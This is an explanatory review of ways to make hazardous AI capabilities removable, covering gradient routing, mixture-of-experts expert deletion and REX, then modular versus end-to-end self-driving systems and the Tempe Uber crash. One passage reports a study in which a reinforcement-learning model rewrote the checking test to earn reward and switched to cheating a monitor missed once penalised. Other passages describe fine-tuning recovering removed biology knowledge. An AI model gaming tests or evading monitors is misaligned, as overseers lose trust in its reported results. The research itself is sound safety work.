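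Clustered gradient routing, described in *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026), is another way to avoid hand-made labels. An algorithm groups the training text by meaning, and a small router selects which block of parameters should learn most from each group. To remove something later, the developer applies an existing unlearning method to the relevant block alone. On two unlearning benchmarks, this damaged the rest of the model less than earlier methods did, but it removed the target material only about as well. Because the last step is ordinary unlearning, the method may also be vulnerable to the same fine-tuning attacks.

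### Entangled capabilities

All these methods depend on a capability having something distinctive for a module to hold. Cloud and colleagues found a case where there was hardly anything distinctive. A small network trained to compress and redraw handwritten digits from 0 to 4 could also redraw 5 to 9, which it had never processed, because all digits consist of similar strokes. The researchers could store the two groups in separate halves of the compressed form only by adding a strong penalty that pushed the network towards using fewer numbers for each digit. In their blog post, also called *Gradient Routing*, they write that if the whole approach fails, the most likely reason is the drawbacks of forcing such unnatural divisions on a network.

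Cybersecurity may be a case of this kind. In GRAM's experiments, the cybersecurity module was trained on academic papers about security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, while the core was trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting the papers. Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, so the experiments don't show whether deleting the module would make a capable model worse at writing exploits. Their models were too small for a test of exploit writing to be very informative.

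### After pretraining

GRAM and SGTM both require training a model from scratch, so developers can't apply them to existing models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model that has already been pretrained.

Nobody has yet shown what happens to GRAM's modules when a developer then trains a new model to follow instructions and hold conversations. If the virology module is on during that stage, the core might learn some virology from answers produced with the module. If it is off, the module might no longer work properly with a core that has changed without it.

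Ward, Hu and colleagues found in October 2026 that gradient routing itself can work at this later stage (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*). They used it to remove a bad habit instead of a body of knowledge. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward for succeeding at tasks and may learn to cheat. Their 8-billion-parameter model had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code and return a test that checked the answer, so it could earn the reward by rewriting the test. An automatic monitor caught one way of cheating and missed two others.

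When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model switched to a kind that the monitor missed and used it in about 26% of attempts. Their method, GRAFT, kept the reward unchanged and let the flagged attempts update only a removable module. The model cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training, but almost never after the researchers deleted the module. Its puzzle-solving rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

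In the puzzle experiment, there was little cheating that the monitor missed for the module to absorb, although the result looks like absorption. The model could still earn its reward by cheating in the way the monitor caught, so training did not push it to find another way. That is useful in itself, but it is little evidence of whether a virology module would absorb a kind of virology text that the labels always miss.

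GRAM was not in any of Anthropic's production models when the company described the research in July. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company is "not sure it ever will be". Roland and colleagues expect that building it into a production system would take considerable work, and one of their results suggests why. Large training runs usually process each batch in pieces and add up the gradients before updating the model. When gradients from general text mixed into the modules' updates this way in a 200-million-parameter GRAM model, the compute ratio on retained subjects fell from 1.11 to 0.75. Scores on the removed subjects were about the same either way, so a developer who checked only the removal would not have noticed that the vetted laboratory was getting a much weaker model.

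## Mixture-of-experts models and whether experts work as switches

GRAM requires a new training run with an unusual design, but many large language models already use a mixture of experts, which splits their MLP layers into parts. Each of these layers has dozens or hundreds of small parallel networks, called experts, and a learned router that picks a few of them for every token. If a few experts held all of a model's knowledge of virology, a developer could delete them from the public copy without any special training. Whether this works depends on what the experts learn, and developers adopted the design mainly to save computation.

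### How a token reaches an expert

The experts take the place of the single MLP layer in a transformer block, and every token still passes through the same attention layers. Let $x$ be the list of numbers for a token as it enters the layer. The router multiplies $x$ by a learned table of weights $W_r$ to get a score for each of the $N$ experts, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

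$$r(x) = W_r\,x, \qquad p_i(x) = \frac{e^{r_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j(x)}}$$

The layer runs only the $K$ experts with the highest scores. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of those experts, the output is a weighted sum of their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{p_i(x)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} p_j(x)}$$

Some models skip the rescaling and use $p_i$ directly, and some add a shared expert that processes every token. Since most experts are idle for any one token, a model can have far more parameters without more computation per token. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites designs that use only 2–15% of their parameters for each token.

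Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two per token. A token in a question about viruses gets scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, which convert to probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, so the layer runs experts 1 and 2. It rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and outputs $0.73\,E_1(x) + 0.27\,E_2(x)$.

Now suppose the developer thinks expert 1 holds the model's virology knowledge and disables it by setting its score to minus infinity. Experts 2 and 3 then have the highest scores, and the output becomes $0.62\,E_2(x) + 0.38\,E_3(x)$. An expert that would otherwise have been idle replaces expert 1, whereas nothing replaces a GRAM module when it is off. If experts 2 and 3, or experts in other layers, also learned some virology, the model may still answer virology questions almost as well as before.

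Deleting a few experts at random can have little effect on a model's accuracy. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* tested this on an enlarged version of Intern-S2 with 256 original experts in each of its 40 layers. Deleting eight original experts at random from every layer reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 79.4% to 78.9%, averaged over five random choices. To remove a capability this way, a developer would have to find the right experts to delete, if any exist.

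### What ordinary training puts in the experts

Early findings were discouraging for the idea that experts could work as switches. The experts of Mixtral, an open-weight model described in 2024, showed little specialisation by subject. In OpenMoE, the experts seemed to respond to particular tokens whatever the context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, 2026) doubt that either result is typical. They suspect that Mixtral's experts began as copies of a single network, and that OpenMoE had not trained for long enough. They tested a newer model, gpt-oss-20b, on the word "apple" in everyday text and in computer code. The model used largely the same experts for the word in both contexts in the first layer, but the overlap was smaller in later layers.

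The router only multiplies and adds, so two tokens with similar representations get similar scores. The choice of expert therefore depends on whatever distinctions the network makes between tokens at that layer, and the subject of the text is only one of these.

Training also discourages experts from dividing up the work by subject. A router left to itself tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn little. Developers usually prevent this with a load-balancing loss, such as

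$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LB}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,\bar{P}_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $\bar{P}_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and one active per token, this loss is 1 when the tokens spread evenly and close to 4 when they nearly all go to one expert.

Lasy and colleagues point out that when the developer balances the load over small batches, the router can use all the experts evenly only by splitting each subject among them. This is because a document is mostly about one subject, so a small batch covers only a few subjects.

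Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick reach a similar conclusion by writing each token's representation as $\mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is what all the tokens share and $\xi_i$ is what distinguishes token $i$. They show in a simplified model that if a router's balancing loss is low, $\mu$ must affect every expert's score almost equally. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax output, so $\mu$ has little effect on routing. If a batch were all virology, the subject would presumably be part of $\mu$. The full training objective also rewards good predictions, so real routers should show this effect only in part.

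Experts can also be expected to mix subjects because unrelated skills, such as tax law and plant diseases, are rarely needed for the same token and so hardly interfere with each other. Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialisation. To test for it, they used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break a model's activations down into many narrow features. For each expert in one layer, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether a token would be sent to that expert and grouped them by meaning. An expert devoted to one subject would have all 20 in a single group, while random assignment would spread them over about 17. The averages were 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B, so the experts were slightly more coherent than chance but far from specialised.

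Some experts are used heavily on every subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted exam questions into nine areas, such as mathematics, law and biomedicine, and listed the experts that three models used most in each. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of experts on both divided by the number on either, so two lists of eight that share seven score 7/9, or 0.78. The average overlap was about 0.87 in all three models. This may overstate the sharing, because the researchers normally recorded the routing at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end similarly. They also found that experts outside this shared group handled more of the subject knowledge.

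*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) probably provides the most useful recent measurement, because it covers the units inside experts. The study ranked individual units in six models by how much each contributed to the output on each kind of text (chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code). Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of their top 6.25% of units, compared with 15–24% for samples of different kinds. Disabling the top units for a subject showed that the model depended on them.

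These units cluster, but not neatly enough for an expert to serve as a switch. For a typical kind of text, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of the units specific to it. Those experts also held units for other subjects, so deleting them would damage those subjects too, and would still leave between a sixth and a third of the specific units in place. This also explains why earlier studies disagreed, since an expert can be used more for medicine than for other subjects without being dedicated to medicine.

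Choosing what to delete is harder still because the units a model uses depend on the form of the task. Even for the same kind of content, the top units for multiple-choice questions and for written answers overlapped by only 35% on average. A developer who picked experts with a multiple-choice test like WMDP could miss much of what the model uses to write out a procedure. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick similarly found that the experts a model uses while reading a prompt do not predict which ones it uses while writing the answer.

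### One expert for each label or owner

A developer who wants each expert to specialise in a subject can assign training text to experts by subject. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, trained models with eight experts in each layer, one for each source of text, such as medical papers, court opinions or Reddit comments. During training, a document's label determines its expert, so there is no learned router. After training, the model can combine the experts for new text, giving more weight to those that have predicted the text well so far.

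They then disabled one expert at a time in their smallest model and compared the result with a model that had never trained on that source. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is higher when a model predicts text worse.

| Source | All experts | Its expert disabled | Never trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
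| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, disabling the expert had most of the effect of never training on the data. Disabling the medical expert was less effective, raising perplexity by 6.2, about two-thirds of the 9.5 increase from leaving medical papers out of training. Gururangan and colleagues warn that the attention layers and the table of token representations learn from every source, so disabling an expert does not guarantee that the model has forgotten anything. They did not test how quickly fine-tuning would restore the model's performance on a disabled source.

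*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) freezes the shared layers. It is designed for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. The developer first trains a public model with 7 billion parameters. Each data owner then copies the public model's MLP layers to create an expert, and trains only that expert and its row of the router table while the public model stays fixed. The row starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, so the router sends similar text to that expert. To combine the experts, the developer puts them side by side and stacks their router rows into one table. If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes that owner's expert and its row.

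This removes the data in the strict sense, because no remaining parameter has ever learned from it. As with filtering, anyone who wants the knowledge back has to teach it to a model that never had it. The design also works well for enabling capabilities. Adding seven such experts raised the average score over 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4, and the mathematics score from 8.2 to 48.5.

But removing an owner's data does not necessarily remove the model's knowledge of a subject. Shi and colleagues filtered news articles out of the public training data and used them to train a separate news expert. Removing that expert lowered the score for writing news and hardly affected unrelated tasks. Yet the public model alone scored 76.0 at writing news, compared with 80.7 for the full model with all the experts. The public model had evidently learned most of what the test required from the rest of the web.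 A developer could train a virology expert in the same way, but would depend on a filter to keep virology out of the public model.

*Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) shows that removal can be exact even when the shared layers did learn from the unwanted data, provided that the developer combined them reversibly. Its method merges $D$ separately trained models into a mixture of experts. If the shared parameters are a simple average $\bar{\theta}$ of those in the separate models, the developer can take model $k$ out again:

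$$\bar{\theta}_{\text{new}} = \frac{D\,\bar{\theta} - \theta_k}{D-1}$$

Nobody can do this with an ordinary network, where each training step depends on all the earlier ones and there is no separate $\theta_k$ to subtract.

### Letting documents choose their experts

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, look for a way to get subject-specific experts without labels or separate owners. Their method, published in May 2026, uses the fact that the tokens of one document are usually about the same subject. The router averages its probabilities over the $T$ tokens of the document and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages as a pool:

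$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t)\right)$$

Every token in that document must then pick its experts from $\mathcal{D}$. The researchers balance the load over a large and varied batch, so different documents can use different pools and no single document has to use every expert. They also draw the pool size $d$ at random for each document, because a model trained with one pool size worked badly with any other.

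Researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for any token, on a trillion tokens. It has 128 experts per layer, one of them shared, and it performed about as well as a standard mixture of experts of the same size. To test whether part of the model could work alone, they took one subject at a time, kept the experts that the router used most on a few sample questions, and discarded the rest. Keeping 25% of the experts lowered the average score by about 1 percentage point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3. The standard model lost about 10 points when it kept 25% of its experts and about 15 when it kept 12.5%.

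Wang, Bhagia and Min also clustered tokens by their routing. The clusters in EMO matched subjects such as health or US politics, while those in the standard model matched grammatical categories such as prepositions and definite articles.

This shows that a small set of experts can handle a subject, but withholding that subject requires that the other experts cannot. The researchers tested each reduced model only on the subject whose experts they had kept. They did not test a model with only the mathematics experts on biology, nor did they remove the biology experts from an otherwise complete model, as a developer would to withhold virology. The closest evidence is that reduced models did badly on the exam's miscellaneous category compared with models of the same size trained from scratch. This suggests that the discarded experts held something the others lacked, but it does not identify a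 subject that was lost.

Deleting the virology experts may not remove everything the model learned about virology, because the shared expert and the attention layers learn from every document. Pool sizes also range from 8 to all 127 of the other experts, so the average document can draw on about half of them. Some virology documents will therefore train experts far from the usual virology group. Wang, Bhagia and Min mention switching off subjects such as gambling or biomedicine only as a future direction.

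They also tried adding the pool rule late, during a final 50 billion tokens of training for a standard model. Cutting this model to a quarter of its experts lowered its MMLU score by 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 points when the rule applied from the start. Late training can therefore make an existing model somewhat more modular, though applying the rule from the start works better.

### Moving knowledge into new experts

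*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) goes further with finished models. Its method, REX ("relocating into removable experts"), is meant to move hazardous knowledge into new experts, which the developer can include for vetted users and delete for everyone else. The researchers tested it on three open-weight models, and the steps below come from their biology experiment on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

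1. **Adding experts.** They count how often the router picks each expert on hazardous biology text and on general text. In every layer, they copy the eight experts with the largest difference, together with their router rows. They also halve the strength of the originals. Leaving these at full strength would make them compete with the copies, and setting them to zero would badly damage general ability.

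2. **Masking gradients.** As in SGTM, only the removable experts may learn from hazardous text, and the model handles general text without them. Attention and the other shared layers are frozen. On Qwen3.5, the new experts were frozen at this stage too, so they held only what the researchers had copied into them, and the hazardous text trained just the router.

3. **Training the router.** Two additional losses separate the traffic. If $\bar{z}$ is the average share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts, the first loss is proportional to

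$$\max(0,\ 0.75 - \bar{z}) \ \text{on hazardous text}, \qquad \max(0,\ \bar{z} - 0.02) \ \text{on general text}$$

   so it is zero once the new experts get at least 75% of the weight on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text. A second loss pushes the scores of the new experts on general text below those of the experts that the router would normally pick. This matters because an expert can be among the top few and still get very little weight.

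4. **Excision.** They delete the new experts and their router rows.

5. **Clean-up.** They apply a light RMU to the experts that remain in three early layers, to suppress the hazardous knowledge left there.

The finished model scored 80.8% on WMDP's biology questions with the new experts attached and 32.4% without them, a drop of 48.4 points. Removing the experts lowered its MMLU score by only 2.9 points. The public version scored 77.2% on MMLU, 5.2 points below the original Qwen3.5, and most of that loss was in biology and health. On Intern-S2, the public version answered 68.2% of the MMLU questions in those neighbouring subjects correctly, compared with 85.8% for a model that had gone through only the clean-up.

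The vetted version works well. On the WMDP tests, it scored within 2.3 to 6.0 points of the original model after both were further trained on instructions, across all three models and both subjects.

The 48.4-point fall overstates how much knowledge was in the new experts. Before the clean-up, deleting the same experts lowered the score by only 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%. The clean-up then disturbed how the remaining experts process hazardous text. With the new experts attached, such text can probably bypass much of that disturbance, which would explain why deleting them lowered the score more after the clean-up.

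### What the clean-up left behind

The original Qwen3.5 scored 83.2%, so moving and deleting the experts removed about a third of its advantage over guessing. Shortcuts in the questions may explain some of the remaining accuracy, but probably not most of it. The rest must come from knowledge in the original experts or in the shared layers, which REX never changes. The shared layers include the attention layers, which a developer cannot delete. Gururangan and colleagues had warned about this weakness in DEMix, and it is more serious here because the original model had learned biology without restrictions.

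RMU can suppress what remains, but fine-tuning tends to undo it. The researchers therefore trained the public and rival models further on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, excluding the life sciences. REX rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. RMU alone, the best of nine rival methods before this training, rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

However, the 42.8% comes from a procedure that only the developer can follow, because the public model doesn't include the new experts. The researchers reattached those experts, trained the complete model, and then deleted the experts again. During training, the router sent biology-related text mainly to the new experts, so deleting them removed much of what the model had learned or recovered from that text. The researchers also trained the public model directly, which is closer to what an outsider could do, and the results were much worse. The table gives percentage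 accuracy on the biology questions.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Deleted, then cleaned up | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Cleaned-up model trained directly | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Trained with experts attached, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, direct training returned the score almost exactly to its level before the clean-up. The simplest explanation is that the clean-up only suppressed knowledge, while the effect of deleting the experts lasted. Deleting them had some value, since Qwen3.5 with the same clean-up but no deleted experts went back up to 78.8%. But a model that still scores 63% after training on text without any life sciences is far from equivalent to one that never learned the subject. An attacker would also train on biology papers, which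 the researchers did not test.

REX gives the first evidence on whether removable parts survive instruction training, a question GRAM left open. They kept working in all three models, and the developer could still serve both groups of users from one training run. On Intern-S2, though, the public version's biology score rose from 29.6% to 55.0% during instruction training, even with the new experts attached. A developer who tested the public version only before instruction training would have greatly underestimated the biology capability of the released model.

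The cybersecurity results were steadier. On Qwen3.5, the score fell from 57.6% to 28.2% after the clean-up, and direct training brought it back up to 35.9%. The researchers had only 7 million tokens of hazardous cybersecurity text, compared with 164 million for biology, and the new experts never received as large a share of the routing. These scores come from multiple-choice questions, and the parts of a model that answer such questions overlap only partly with those that produce written answers. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the public version could still write an exploit.

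## Self-driving systems: end-to-end networks and modular stacks

The removable parts of a language model still share layers with the rest of it, whereas developers of self-driving cars started with separate programs connected by explicit interfaces. Over the past few years, most of them have replaced many of those programs with a few large networks. They have to show that a car will almost never do something dangerous, and they disagree about whether separate parts make this easier to show.

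### What crosses each interface

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* describes the classical design as a chain of stages. Suppose a cyclist ahead of the car is approaching a parked van.

| Stage | What it does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and localisation | Collects data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and finds the car's place on a detailed map | Images, distances and the car's position |
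| Perception | Detects and classifies objects | "Bicycle, 30 m ahead, moving at 5 m/s" |
| Prediction | Forecasts the next several seconds | "Bicycle moves left around the van" |
| Planning | Chooses a safe and comfortable path | A series of positions and speeds for the car |
| Control | Carries out the plan | Steering, throttle and brake commands |

These interfaces are narrow. Perception reduces millions of numbers from a camera to a short list that a person can read, so engineers can test it by comparing the list with what was on the road. But the list contains only what engineers chose to include. A cyclist who glances over her shoulder is probably about to pull out, but the planner can use that clue only if an engineer has added a field for it.

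According to the same review, the design struggled in cities because engineers spent years adding rules for rare situations but kept encountering new ones. Many systems also depended on expensive lidar and constantly updated maps.

### One network from cameras to controls

The idea of training a network to steer directly from camera images dates to a 1989 project called Alvinn, according to Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz. The approach became commercially important when carmakers could collect driving data from large fleets. In 2024 Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD), in which a network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code.

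Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2026), says in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that thirty seconds of video from seven cameras, with the other inputs, comes to roughly two billion tokens. The network has to turn these into about two tokens, for the next steering command and the next acceleration. With so many inputs, there are many accidental correlations, and a network could learn to brake when tree branches shake.

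*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* divides the training into two phases. In the first, the network learns to imitate good human drivers. This makes it competent in ordinary traffic, but people rarely meet the most dangerous situations and don't handle them consistently. In the second, the network trains by reinforcement learning, often in simulated emergencies, and is rewarded for keeping safe margins, driving smoothly and needing few interventions.

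An end-to-end network can still produce readable outputs. Tesla's can identify vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, reconstruct the scene in three dimensions and explain a decision in words. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) says that only the control actions matter in the car and that the other outputs are auxiliary. Engineers use these auxiliary outputs to find out what went wrong.

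### Where the companies stand

Tesla and the British company Wayve are closest to the single-network end of the range. Wayve trains one large model for the whole task. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that building a separate network for each application would overload the company. But Wayve's own diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

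Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, builds its driving system from three large components. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A vision-language model trained using Gemini interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning car beside an open lane. A "world decoder" uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path. According to a slide by Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, objects, text tokens, rationales and embeddings pass between these components. Embeddings are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training. A separate validation layer checks every proposed path before the car follows it.

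General Motors has a similar plan, which Agarwal (2026) describes in *Compound AI*. Shared encoders feed the part that generates the car's path, and decoders turn the same information into readable tracks and maps, which the path generator also uses. Guardrails then check the path against physical limits, drivable space and safety margins. GM intends to build one system with every capability and distil from it products ranging from basic driver assistance to driverless cars. These products resemble the capability profiles of a language model, though GM chooses them by cost, sensors and how much it can validate.

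Mobileye keeps more of the classical structure. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes independently developed layers for perception, planning and actuation, with some hand-written safety rules. Nvidia supplies carmakers, including Mercedes-Benz, with models, data and simulation tools. In January 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a car that runs an end-to-end model alongside a classical stack, with an evaluator that chooses between them.

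Waymo's and Tesla's designs have become much more similar. Waymo used to have separate models for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, which its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls "modular spaghetti". Waymo now trains its few large components together, with gradients running through all of them, so its system is end-to-end even though it has modules. Tesla has added the kind of readable outputs that a modular system already has.

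Understanding AI considers the remaining architectural differences overrated, because Waymo's system without the sensor fusion encoder would look much like Tesla's. I would put more weight on the validation layer. Waymo explains that readable objects make it possible to validate a path while the car is driving. Removing the encoder would remove much of that ability.

Modules trained together may also become harder to interpret than their names suggest, and a module labelled "perception" is of little use to an inspector who cannot interpret its output. Bosch still divides its system into perception, fusion and planning, but its technology chief, Mathias Pillin, told a 2025 conference that the interfaces between these modules adapt during training. Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* reports that an audience member asked how interpretable this leaves the interfaces and did not get a clear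 answer.

### Choices that are hard to write down

In Elluswamy's best example in favour of end-to-end training, a Tesla on a two-way road comes to a large puddle that it can avoid only by moving into the oncoming lane, and it does so. A programmer would have to assign one penalty to driving through water and another to entering the oncoming lane, and the second would depend on how far ahead the road is visible and whether anyone is coming. In other clips, a Tesla waits for the last of a group of chickens to cross and backs away from some geese that are sitting still. Elluswamy calls such decisions "mini-trolley problems", according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, and argues that they are easier to learn from human drivers than to write in code.

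Human drivers also have bad habits. Many roll slowly through stop signs, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz note that Tesla had to remove those examples from its training data. In their view, this only moves the hand-written code from the car to the selection of data, where bugs may be harder to find. They are right that someone still has to decide what good driving is. But rejecting a bad example is usually much easier than writing a rule that works well on every road, so the puddle argument still holds.

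The other part of Tesla's case is that interfaces lose information. In one video, a car ahead begins to spin and slides away from the Tesla's lane. A simple prediction program would conclude that the danger is passing. The Tesla was already braking, at roughly 4 m/s², before the other car hit a barrier and bounced back. A modular system could do the same if its perception stage reported the skid and its prediction stage knew what a skid leads to, but somebody would have had to think of that beforehand. (A company's best video doesn't tell us how often its system reacts so well.)

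Waymo agrees with much of this. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables that is enough for good driving, so Waymo's components exchange embeddings as well as objects.

### The crash in Tempe

A 2018 crash illustrates how information can be lost at the interface between modules. On the night of 18 March, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs what the software did.

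The car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour, or 20 metres a second. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The perception stage gave each object a label, such as "vehicle" or "bicycle". The prediction stage then used the label and the object's earlier positions to work out where it would go. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded before the change.

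| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

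The software never predicted that the pedestrian would keep walking across the road, although the sensors had followed her for several seconds. The sensor data included her movement, but the software lost that information between perception and prediction.

The system detected an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left, but a separate design decision delayed its response. Uber was worried about false alarms, so its software held back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. After that second, it was designed to brake hard only if this would avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed gradually. The Volvo's own automatic braking was set to switch off during tests of Uber's system. The operator was watching a video, and the investigators named her as the probable cause, with Uber, the state of Arizona and Herzberg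 as contributing factors, according to Green's *Death By Uber 4*.

The crash partly supports the case for end-to-end training, since a hand-made rule at a boundary between modules discarded the most important fact about a pedestrian. But the boundary also let investigators read each label and predicted path, find the rule that caused the trouble and ask whether Uber had changed it. Uber had, and it told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, as Fortune (2019) reported. An end-to-end network would not have had that rule, but it might still have failed, because its training data would probably have included few examples of people pushing bicycles across dark roads.

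### The arithmetic of rare failures

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue for engineered systems on the grounds that failures must be very rare. Carmakers that work with Mobileye want an average of 10 million hours of driving between critical failures. According to public data, the spring 2024 version of FSD went about 10 hours between critical interventions. That figure is out of date, since Tesla has begun running robotaxis with nobody inside, but the harder part of the argument concerns the final improvements needed to reach the target.

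Suppose a system has reached a million hours between failures, and that what remains is 1,000 different situations, each of which occurs once in a billion hours. A fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day will meet about one of them daily. To get to 10 million hours, the company has to fix 900 of the 1,000. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that this takes around three years. On their own assumptions it takes longer, because the fleet meets the remaining situations less and less often as the company fixes them. With $k$ situations left, the average wait for the next is $1000/k$ days, and the total is

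$$\sum_{k=101}^{1000} \frac{1000}{k} \approx 2{,}300 \text{ days}$$

or more than six years, even if no repair ever creates a new problem.

All this assumes that fixing one situation does not help with the others. Tesla replies that large networks generalise. Elluswamy says the company had no Chinese data when it first released its software in China, and that the software drove well there. Developers can also simulate many variations of a rare event. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz admit that nobody knows what the remaining failures look like, and that their example could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

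They also cited Waymo as proof that an engineered system can be safe enough, and observed that no system had reached that level of safety through data alone. The comparison is less clear now that Waymo trains its components end to end.

### How parts can reduce the data needed

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) gives the mathematical side of this argument. If a system fails with probability $\epsilon$, a tester needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ examples to find out whether it is good enough. With far fewer, the tester will probably see no failures, whether the system meets the standard or is twice as bad. For a failure rate of one in 10 million hours, testing takes about 10 million hours, and training is likely to need much more.

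A modular system offers a way round this. Let $D$ be the event that another vehicle is in a dangerous position, and $M$ the event that the detector misses it. A crash of this kind requires both, so

$$P(D \text{ and } M) = P(D)\,P(M \mid D) \le P(D)\,P(M)$$

The inequality rests on the assumption that the detector misses dangerously placed vehicles no more often than vehicles in general. This is plausible because a dangerous vehicle is usually close and easy to detect. If a vehicle is in a dangerous position in one situation out of 1,000, and the detector misses one vehicle in 10,000, the probability that a vehicle is both dangerously placed and missed is at most one in 10 million. The tester can estimate each rate from a few hundred thousand examples, without observing a crash.

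Training benefits in the same way. A vehicle detector can learn from a tractor parked at the roadside, but a network trained only on steering and braking learns almost nothing from it, because the human driver just drove past. That network needs examples of tractors in the car's own lane, which are much rarer.

However, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz later wrote that an end-to-end network that also has to report the vehicles around it will learn from the parked tractor too. The training argument therefore favours labelled intermediate outputs, which a developer can have without separate modules. The testing argument requires more, because a low rate of missed vehicles limits the rate of crashes only if the car's decisions depend on the detections. If a network produces detections and driving decisions as separate outputs, the decisions may not depend on the detections.

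The 2016 result is also proved only for particular cases, not for every task. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies a related question for the kind of step-by-step reasoning language models do. It proves that when the training data include the intermediate steps, the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of steps. According to earlier work it cites, without those steps the number of examples grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which every candidate rule leads to the same final answer, so a learner needs no examples to get the answer right but many to get the steps right. A driving equivalent would be learning to tell apart two kinds of parked vehicle that never affect the car's path.

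### Subsystems that fail together

Mobileye and Waymo both rely on redundancy, meaning that a second subsystem can catch what the first one misses. Suppose that a camera system and a lidar system each miss a dangerous object once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both miss in the same hour with probability

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$$

or once in 100 million hours. Now suppose that 1% of each system's failures have a cause that affects both, such as an object that neither had in its training data. The two then fail together with a probability of about

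$$0.01 \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-6}$$

or once in a million hours. One shared failure in a hundred has cost 99% of the benefit. Making either system better at the other 99% of its failures would hardly help.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow for some dependence by assuming that $P(z_1 \mid z_2) \le c\,P(z_1)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two failures and $c$ would be 1 if they were independent. In their example $c$ is 1.1, and if three subsystems each fail once in a million, all three fail together about once in $10^{18}$. In the camera and lidar example, $c$ is about 100.

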